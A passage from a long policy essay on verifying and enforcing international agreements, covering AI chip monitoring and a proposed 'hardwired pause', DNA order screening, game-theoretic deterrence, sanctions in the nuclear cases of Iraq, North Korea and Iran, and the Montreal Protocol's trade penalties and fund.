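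Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computers "a tall order", because each government must be sure the other cannot use them to steal its models. A less intrusive method is to infer the type of work from power use and network traffic. Software has recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy, but only when the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work.

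Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. In one design that Scher and Thiergart favour, groups of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but have very slow links to everything outside. These groups could still serve text to customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Governments could do this with small changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had access to the building.

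#### Devices in and around the chip

Ideally, the chip itself would keep a trustworthy record. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them. One stronger design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and it stops part of the chip if the allowance runs out before the owner gets a new licence. Another design puts a guard processor beside the chip in a sealed case. The guard processor monitors the data going in and out of the chip, and erases its secret keys if somebody breaks the seal.

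Ansari argues that these devices need not be impossible to defeat, provided tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals used in nuclear inspections. A government with a specialist laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but altering thousands this way would be impractical. A more serious danger is that a government secretly alters the design or the production line, which could compromise every chip made there.

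#### People

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One is built into the chips and two use external devices. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These three need little new technology, and a defector exposed the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A company with thousands of employees would struggle to keep a forbidden training run secret, but a government could select staff for loyalty and threaten their families.

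#### What is ready

| Method | State of development | Time the rest might take |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of known data centres | Ready, if the host government allows it | None, apart from recruiting and training inspectors |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Ready for large sites | Unknown for small or hidden ones |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, but untested for this purpose | None |
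| Chip registry and location checks | Partly available | About a year for basic checks, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Repeating declared workloads | Early research methods | Years, including the trusted computers |
| Guard processor in a sealed case | Design only | Under two years for one version that could fit existing chips, according to Scher and Thiergart; longer for high security |
| Metering and off-switches built into chips | Design only | 18 months to four years, then about four more for the new chips to spread, according to estimates that Ansari cites |

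The built-in devices would therefore take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread. Ansari points out that the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed, and that chip-making may not stay concentrated enough for governments to impose them. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are probably right about the engineering. But physical access was one of the things the United States refused when it rejected inspections under the biological weapons treaty, so a treaty signed soon would depend on the kind of verification governments like least.

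### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed controlling what factories produce so that inspectors would have less to watch. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, which Mint also published in English.

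The plan relies on the difference between training a model and running a finished one, called inference. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would leave out or restrict operations that training requires, and some would have an approved model built permanently into the circuits. Governments would register the existing training chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and phase them out as the new ones arrived. People could still use AI, and scientists could still train models openly at a few internationally supervised sites.

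The researchers assume that the United States and China both want a pause but do not trust each other. To enforce the pause, the two governments and their partners would control chips that can train AI, lithography machines and rare earths.

Stopping chip production would address a weakness of ordinary pauses, which become harder to enforce as countries accumulate chips. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both stop training but keep adding chips. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more computing power. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, this spending exceeds what the pause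 is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would never begin.

These dates depend on invented values for each country's interests, so they are not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and a hardwired pause should slow it down by stopping the growth in training chips. Better training methods would still help anyone who cheated.

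#### Chips that already exist

About 20 million chips capable of training AI would already exist when the pause began. The training run in the example uses 145,000 chips, less than 1% of that total. A census that found 99% of all chips would miss about 200,000, enough for a forbidden run if one violator held them.

Fithian answers that AI chips are expensive and leave long paper trails, since companies report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. This is convincing for an American company but less so for a government that buys chips through front companies or takes them from its own firms. Until inference-only chips replace the old ones, the pause would depend on the registries and inspections described above rather than being hardwired, and Fithian concedes that the verification tools are still under development.

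#### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication, and start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are probably far larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can train models that large.

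Distributed training would make satellite monitoring much less useful. A violator could divide the 145,000 chips among 145 sites, each drawing about a megawatt. But the violator would still need all 145,000 chips, so controlling chip production would work equally well against many small sites or one large one. This is the best argument for regulating chips instead of buildings, and Scher and Thiergart also recommend giving priority to chips.

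#### Models already in circulation

A pause on training does not affect models that developers have already released for public download. Nobody can recall them, and adapting one to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally. For a model the size of the example, 1% would occupy about 1,450 chips for 100 days. Developers can also get better results from a finished model without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question.

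*The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar regime and would let people keep running existing models, because it does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If a model that dangerous appeared, it says, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it. Inference-only chips that accept only approved models would help, but older chips could still run unapproved ones. The pause is therefore a way to prevent more capable models, and it would have to begin before anyone released one too dangerous to leave in circulation.

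Mint acknowledges other problems with the plan. The companies whose models were approved could become privileged monopolists, and governments might lose patience. Other countries might also learn to make their own advanced chips. Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Ansari cites experts who disagree about how far behind China is, and a model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own industry.

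### Screening orders for DNA

When a company screens a DNA order, it checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes that come from dangerous microbes or encode toxins. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

A match does not prove bad intent, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a dangerous virus. A biologist therefore reviews the match, and the company checks whether the customer is a real person, works at the institution named on the order, and has a suitable laboratory and purpose. The company can then fill the order, ask for more evidence, or refuse and alert the authorities.

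Many of the largest DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. The industry estimates that the consortium's members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. No international body inspects their screening.

At the start of 2026, no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required every DNA company to screen every order.

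- In the United States, a White House framework of 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even the original framework did not bind companies whose customers received no federal money.
- The United Kingdom issued screening guidance in October 2024, but companies may ignore it.
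- The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. It takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.
- About 40 governments belong to the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls. They require licences to export genetic material from listed pathogens, but these controls do not cover sales within a country.

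Benchtop synthesisers weaken the system because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA itself, so no supplier sees the sequence. The best place for a check is then the manufacturer, which can investigate buyers, build screening software into the machine and record who owns each one. The 2024 American framework covered these manufacturers as well as DNA companies. Inspectors could count machines and supplies of the chemicals the machines use, but they would learn less than they would from reading DNA orders.

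Screening software also needs updating as AI improves. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that widely used programs had missed some AI-designed variants of known toxins. After the suppliers updated their software, it caught most of these variants. DNA companies can fix this kind of weakness quickly if somebody tests for it and tells them.

Even perfect screening of DNA orders would not verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, because a government can make DNA in its own laboratories or grow bacteria from samples it already has. Screening mainly hinders individuals and small groups, whom inspectors of state facilities would be unlikely to find, so it is more useful alongside inspections than as a replacement for them.

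### Which is easier to verify, and for how long

Large-scale AI training is easier to verify at present than biological work. A violator would need around 100,000 expensive chips from a handful of suppliers and as much electricity as a small city uses, while making a biological weapon requires nothing comparable.

This advantage applies only to training at the frontier, and it is temporary. If training efficiency doubles or triples each year, satellites will no longer be able to detect a run equivalent to today's in about two and a half to four years. Control over the chip supply should last longer, because it does not depend on finding a building. It would weaken once more countries could make advanced chips, or once a violator could train a dangerous model on a few unregistered ones, but nobody can predict with much confidence when either will happen.

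DNA screening will probably weaken more gradually, as benchtop machines improve and spread. Governments can already make screening compulsory without a treaty or a new invention. For AI, the urgent task is to register chips as they leave the factory, because inspectors may later have to search for any that are sold untracked.

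## Sanctions: who punishes a violator, and the nuclear record

An inspector who finds a hidden data centre can report it but cannot force the government responsible to shut it down. No police force has authority over states, so other governments have to punish the violator, whether alone, in a group or through the UN Security Council.

### Six ways to answer a breach

| Response | Who decides | Example |
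|---|---|---|
| Matching breach | Each of the other parties | One country raises its tariffs, so the other does the same |
| Countermeasure | The injured state | The United States moves to bar French flights in 1978 |
| Lost reputation | Every government separately | Others demand stricter inspections in the next treaty |
| Exclusion from shared benefits | The states or bodies that provide them | A port detains a tanker without the right certificate |
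| Security Council sanctions | At least nine of 15 members, with no veto | An arms embargo on Iran |
| Force | The Security Council, or a state that claims self-defence | The 2025 air strikes on Iran |

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach. The threat of suspension is effective in trade, where each country wants to keep selling to the other. It is nearly useless against biological weapons, because most governments don't want them and a second stockpile would endanger the countries that had kept the rules. If a state broke a limit on AI training, its rivals could easily resume their own training, but then nobody would be observing the limit.

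A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state may take against another state that has wronged it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The aim must be to bring the violator back into compliance, the harm must be in proportion to the wrong, and the measure may not involve force. In 1978, for example, French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris during a dispute over the airline's right to change aircraft in London. The United States prepared to bar some French flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal upheld its right to do so. Lawyers still disagree about whether a state that has not been specifically injured may take countermeasures, as would often be the case if a distant government made germ weapons.

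The American law professor Andrew Guzman gave reputation a central place in *How International Law Works* (2008). A government that breaks one promise makes its other promises less believable, so it gets worse terms in later agreements or no agreement at all. Nobody has to organise this punishment. But other governments first have to learn of the breach, and they may then distrust the violator on weapons but still trust it on trade. Guzman expected reputation to matter least when the stakes are highest, because a government that fears for its survival will accept a bad reputation.

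Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro of Yale University argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that law can work without police by excluding violators from the benefits of cooperation, which they call "outcasting". Medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police, outlawed serious offenders and forbade anyone to help them. Some environmental treaties apply the same principle by restricting trade with non-parties. Outcasting fails if the violator can do without the benefit or get it from somebody else.

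The Security Council can order every UN member to stop trading with a violator or to freeze its assets, and it can authorise force. Without that authorisation, the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments claim that self-defence includes strikes on a weapons programme that may threaten them later. Most international lawyers reject this argument unless an attack is imminent.

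### When a promise holds without a world government

Game theorists have worked out when the threat of a breach in return is enough to deter cheating. Suppose two states choose in each round between restraint and cheating. Each gets 3 points if both show restraint and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If there is only one round, both will cheat, because cheating earns more points whatever the other state does.

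Repetition changes this if each state shows restraint until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Let d be the value today of one point in the next round, as in the tariff model that Downs and colleagues used. A state that keeps its promise can expect

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + d + d² + … = (5 − 4d) ÷ (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ 0.5. This means that a point in the next round must be worth at least half as much as a point now.

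Now suppose that nobody notices the cheating for four rounds. The cheater gets 5 points in each of them before the punishment begins:

5 + 5d + 5d² + 5d³ + d⁴ + d⁵ + … = (5 − 4d⁴) ÷ (1 − d)

Restraint now requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4d⁴, so d⁴ must be at least 0.5 and d at least 0.84. The same calculation works for any delay.

| Rounds of cheating before discovery | Lowest d at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
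| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

At the value of 0.95 that Downs and colleagues chose, restraint lasts as long as the delay is no more than 13 rounds. If a round is a year, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which lasted about 20 years, exceeded that limit and would not have been deterred. Inspectors can therefore help states keep their promises by shortening the delay, even if they cannot punish anyone.

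Punishment is harder in practice than in the model. Once a state has cheated, both states would gain by returning to restraint, so a state that cheats may expect forgiveness. A leader who expects to lose office or face an invasion has a low d. When there are many parties, each may wait for another to punish a violator, because punishing also harms the punisher.

### A cheater that wins for good

The model also assumes that the other state will still be able to punish cheating. Suppose instead that one round of cheating gives the cheater a decisive advantage, worth 5 points in every round from then on. Cheating is then worth 5 ÷ (1 − d), which is always more than the 3 ÷ (1 − d) from keeping the promise. With d at 0.95, cheating is worth 100 points and keeping the promise 60. Caring more about the future no longer gives a state a reason to keep its promise, because a cheater expects its advantage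 to last.

The advantage need not be certain. If cheating has a probability p of winning for good, and otherwise leads to the usual punishment, restraint lasts only if

d × (1 − p) ≥ 0.5

At a d of 0.95, the promise breaks down once p exceeds about 47%.

This matters for AI because some researchers expect the first country with a sufficiently capable system to use it to speed up its own research, and perhaps to disable its rivals' defences. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but the nuclear record gives some reason for doubt. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the United States had a large nuclear lead in the 1940s and 1950s and tried to keep it, but had lost most of it by the early 1960s. Soviet spies had also obtained secrets from the wartime bomb project. A developer might lose control of its own system,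 too, which should make such a lead less attractive. But governments act on what they expect, so one that expected a decisive advantage could break a treaty even if it was mistaken.

One possible answer is to strike before a violator's advantage becomes decisive. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state making this threat would have to notice the bid in time, and if it misjudged what a rival was doing, it might attack a country that was keeping its promises.

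Another answer is to make cheating difficult from the start. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare this with taxation. An employer can withhold tax before paying wages, or the authorities can pursue the worker for it later. Likewise, a licence built into a chip could block a forbidden training run, while a fine would come after the run, which would be too late if the run could give its owner a decisive advantage.

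### The nuclear bargain and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other parties promised never to acquire such weapons, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

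The same five states can veto any punishment in the Security Council, though the main prohibition does not apply to them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance. Each party without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and install cameras. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field and reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Under the basic agreement they mainly visit declared sites. They can request a special inspection elsewhere but cannot force entry. An optional protocol that the agency adopted in 1997 gives them wider access at short notice.

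If the agency's board of 35 countries finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board can withdraw technical help and report the state to the Security Council. It cannot impose trade sanctions.

Countries that export nuclear technology have also used outcasting. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, these exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later restricted sales to states that did not accept full inspections. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, although India had kept its weapons and still refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

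### Iraq: punishment that outlasted the offence

Iraq was a party to the NPT but had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which IAEA inspectors missed on their regular visits in the 1980s. They learned the programme's size only after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and kept a near-total trade embargo in place to make it comply. Inspectors destroyed what remained of the nuclear programme. By the late 1990s the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb.

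The Security Council has never acted more forcefully against a weapons programme than it did against Iraq's. It could do so because Iraq had lost a war and, for a few years, no permanent member wanted to protect it. The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and international support for it declined.

The way the episode ended did little to encourage compliance. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not prove it. American officials suggested that sanctions would remain as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, and a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to obey. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded without a new Council resolution authorising it, and found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

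### North Korea: leaving before the punishment

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 the IAEA found that samples of the country's plutonium did not match its account of how it had made the material. The agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out.

A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until late 2002, when the two governments fell out over American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

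The IAEA reported North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council passed no resolution until 2006, when North Korea tested several missiles and then a nuclear bomb. Later sanctions became very severe, but North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and still has its weapons. They made an attack, the strongest punishment, too dangerous to be realistic, even though they did not give North Korea the power to dominate anyone.

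Enforcement of the sanctions has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored them for 14 years. Britain accuses Russia of helping North Korea evade the sanctions and of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

### Iran: sanctions, a deal and two wars

Sanctions achieved more against Iran, at least for a time. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its work and passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks added to the pressure. In 2015 Iran agreed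 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept closer inspection, and the Council suspended its sanctions.

#### A way round the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 deal got around the veto with a mechanism they called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them.

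The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a weapon. France has told the Council that this could in theory be enough for about ten bombs, according to *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới.

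Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. The Council failed to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 27 September. According to TRT World's *Iran says it will halt cooperation with IAEA*, the measures include an arms embargo, asset freezes, and bans on uranium enrichment and ballistic missile activity.

The procedure worked as its designers intended, but Russia and China do not accept the result. They say the sanctions ended for good when the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025. In September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel meant to monitor the sanctions. The panel had never started work, because they had rejected all eight experts the UN proposed. The Council's sanctions committee has had no chair all year and cannot meet. Britain says the sanctions still bind every UN member. They may, but the Council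 has no independent way to find out who ignores them. In October the United States promised to set up a separate monitoring group with other countries.

#### Force and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. The Security Council had not authorised the attack, which the Arms Control Association calls illegal. Israel said it was defending itself. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month.

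Iran agreed in September 2025 to let some inspections resume. It cancelled that agreement in November, after the board demanded information about the uranium, according to Colorado Politics' *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections* (2025). A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026) describes an interim deal in June as an attempt to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The deal did not settle the dispute.

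On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) judged new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Russia and China voted against holding the Council's 27 October discussion but could not block it, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. The meeting produced no penalty.

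By November the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It had not verified the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Iran argues that the bombing made safe inspections impossible. This is a serious argument about the ruined sites, but a much weaker one about the undamaged sites, where Iran has also refused access except at the Bushehr power station. Iran, Russia and China want an end to attacks and threats before full inspections resume. The Western governments reply that no state can suspend its inspection agreement on its own, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports.

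Iran may leave the treaty, as North Korea did. According to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers complained that accepting inspections had brought no security and had become "a tool for identifying and targeting" Iran's strengths. Members of parliament have registered ten withdrawal proposals, but Iran's leaders have not publicly responded, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that by early December President Trump was saying he no longer wanted an agreement and would keep up a naval blockade indefinitely.

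It is too soon to say whether force has prevented an Iranian bomb or only delayed one. The strikes damaged factories that would take time to rebuild, but inspectors no longer know how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is kept, as they did before June 2025. Other governments may also notice that Iran was attacked while it was a member of the treaty, whereas nobody has bombed North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. A government that concludes that weapons would protect it better than membership will be less willing to admit inspectors.

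The record is less bleak than these three cases suggest. Most parties to the NPT have never been suspected of wanting a bomb, and some research finds that the treaty restrained a few that might have wanted one. Serious enforcement, though, has depended on the Security Council's permanent members agreeing about the offender. They agreed on Iraq in 1991 and on Iran between 2006 and 2015, but they do not agree now.

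### How far the comparison with AI goes

Scholars and politicians often propose an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that most discussions of such an agency also stress its limits. Hatz still considers the comparison valuable because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946 suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that appears to preserve another country's lead.

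This defence is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because differences between the two technologies count as lessons just as similarities do. The comparison is most useful when it is specific about which part of nuclear control could work for AI.

The measurements used to verify nuclear treaties are hard to replicate for AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nobody has an equally objective test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

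The nuclear approach of controlling materials transfers better to AI. Several researchers treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, and Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that focusing on chips could make AI about as verifiable as nuclear weapons have been. But chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect. Copies of a finished AI model can also spread in a way that nothing in the nuclear world can.

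Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may release several new systems during one negotiation. The destruction of Hiroshima also left governments in little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons, but they have no comparable agreement about the danger of AI.

The NPT is a particularly weak model for restraining the leading AI powers. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. It mainly restrains countries without them. A similar AI treaty might keep dangerous systems out of the hands of smaller countries, which would probably resent it. It would do little about a race between the United States and China, both of which can veto any Security Council action against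 themselves.

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison. Each government watched the other rather than relying on the Council, and could resume building weapons if the other cheated, as in the repeated game. Such treaties can lapse without anyone breaking them. New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. An equivalent for AI would have to let each side discover cheating before the cheater gained an advantage the other could not undo. Each side could also withhold things the other needs, such as chipmaking equipment or rare earths, though export controls can backfire.

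For countries without a veto, negotiators could copy snapback, so that penalties begin automatically unless the parties vote to stop them. Iran's case suggests that negotiators should also decide in advance who will monitor the penalties, and ensure that no single government can block the monitors' appointment or funding.

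## Participation and withdrawal: the ozone and climate treaties compared

A treaty's penalties usually apply only to its members. A government that fears them can refuse to join, or give notice and leave, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that researchers who debate compliance often overlook this option. Penalties therefore do little unless the treaty can also keep its members from leaving.

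States have a reason to stay out of a treaty because they can free ride, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining themselves. If other countries stop damaging the ozone layer, a country that continues to damage it gets the same protection and avoids the expense of stopping.

### Why only four states in 100 would join

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In a simple example of such a model, 100 equal states could each give up a harmful activity. A state that gives it up loses 3.5 points, and every state, including that one, gains 1 point.

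A state that acts alone loses 2.5 points, so no state acts alone. If all 100 states act, each receives 100 points and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 96.5.

Now suppose that some states sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Three members would each receive 3 points and pay 3.5, so they would not bother. Four members would each gain 0.5, and the treaty would stay at that size:

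- None of the four wants to leave. The other three would then give up too, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to nothing.
- No fifth state wants to join. It already gets 4 points for free, and as a member it would receive 5 and pay 3.5, leaving only 1.5.

Each of the 96 outsiders gains eight times as much as a member does. All 100 states together gain 386 points, 4% of the 9,650 they could have had.

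The members could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left. With four members this threat is believable, because the remaining three would have no reason to continue. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes an agreement of this size. Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan agreed to control desert locusts together, and their agreement ends if too few members remain. With 100 members the threat would not be believable, because the 99 that stayed would each have to give up 95.5 points to punish one state. They would probably agree to carry on without it.

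Two rivals can hold each other to an agreement by threatening to break it if the other does, but this threat is much weaker in a large group. Barrett shows that if the parties can renegotiate, three or more may be unable to sustain full cooperation, however patient they are.

### A penalty that a state cannot escape by leaving

Suppose that 99 of the states are already showing restraint and the last is deciding what to do.

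| The last state's choice | No penalty | Fine of 5 on members that cheat | Penalty of 3 on cheats and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Join and cheat | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Stay out | 99 | 99 | 96 |

The fine of 5 stops members from cheating, but a state can avoid it by staying out of the treaty. The penalty of 3 is smaller but works better because a state can't escape it by staying out. A state that shows restraint loses 2.5 points after counting its own benefit, so any penalty above 2.5 on outsiders makes joining worthwhile.

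The worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member, so Barrett concludes that a treaty strong enough to deter states from staying out can also deter cheating without further measures.

The penalty usually depends on how many states impose it. If each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.05 points, the total reduction exceeds 2.5 points only when the treaty has more than 50 members. Members do better by leaving when there are fewer than 50, and outsiders do better by joining when there are more. Negotiators can deal with this by having the treaty take effect only after enough states have ratified it.

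The penalty needed also depends on how many points a state gives up by restraining itself. If it gives up 1.2 points instead of 3.5, a penalty just above 0.2 is enough. If it gives up 20, the penalty must exceed 19. If it gives up less than 1, it will restrain itself without a treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production and use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to end both almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

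Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. The parties have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30* (Jenish, 2025). The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to projections cited in the online encyclopaedia entry *Montreal Protocol*.

#### Trade limits

The protocol penalises non-parties through trade restrictions. An earlier version of the rules, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-parties. They considered banning goods made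 with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts washed in a CFC solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

Barrett thinks other governments believed the members' threat to limit trade because the members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without trade limits, CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their products back to the members, a problem economists call leakage. The members never had to extend their import bans to goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Barrett suspects the protocol's trade limits violate world trade rules against discrimination, but no country had complained when he wrote.

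#### Money for poorer states

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. They expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and they blamed rich countries for the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

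Barrett considers these payments essential to making the trade threat fair. Some poor countries had little stake in the ozone layer, so it would have been hard to justify punishing them for refusing to pay for its repair. But the payments also had to be enforced, so the fund replaced the problem of making poor countries cut CFCs with that of making rich countries pay.

#### Cheap substitutes

The protocol was also easier to keep than most environmental treaties. Companies replaced CFCs in many aerosol cans with cheap gases, and chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes for other uses. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it would cost, even if no other country acted. In the model, the cost of restraint to the United States was therefore below 1.

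Downs and colleagues, who want stronger enforcement of treaties, therefore have some reason to call the early protocol shallow. But American self-interest does not explain why every other country joined, including some that would have found CFCs cheaper. Trade limits and payments better explain why those countries joined. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because the parties introduced both within a few years.

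#### Members in difficulty

A party that cannot meet its obligations can report itself to a committee of ten parties. The committee usually agrees a timetable with the government and may recommend help. If that fails, the parties can issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the protocol, including the right to trade as a member. If a party is still producing a chemical for its own use after the deadline, UNEP's *Article 4A* forbids it to export used or recycled stocks of that chemical, except for destruction.

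In 1995 Russia said it could not stop producing CFCs on time. Barrett writes that the other parties threatened, mostly by implication, to restrict its trade, and that the threat worked. They also offered help, and foreign donors paid to close the last Russian plants in 2000. The threat alone would probably not have been enough, because Russia's economy had collapsed.

### CFC-11: how cheating came to light

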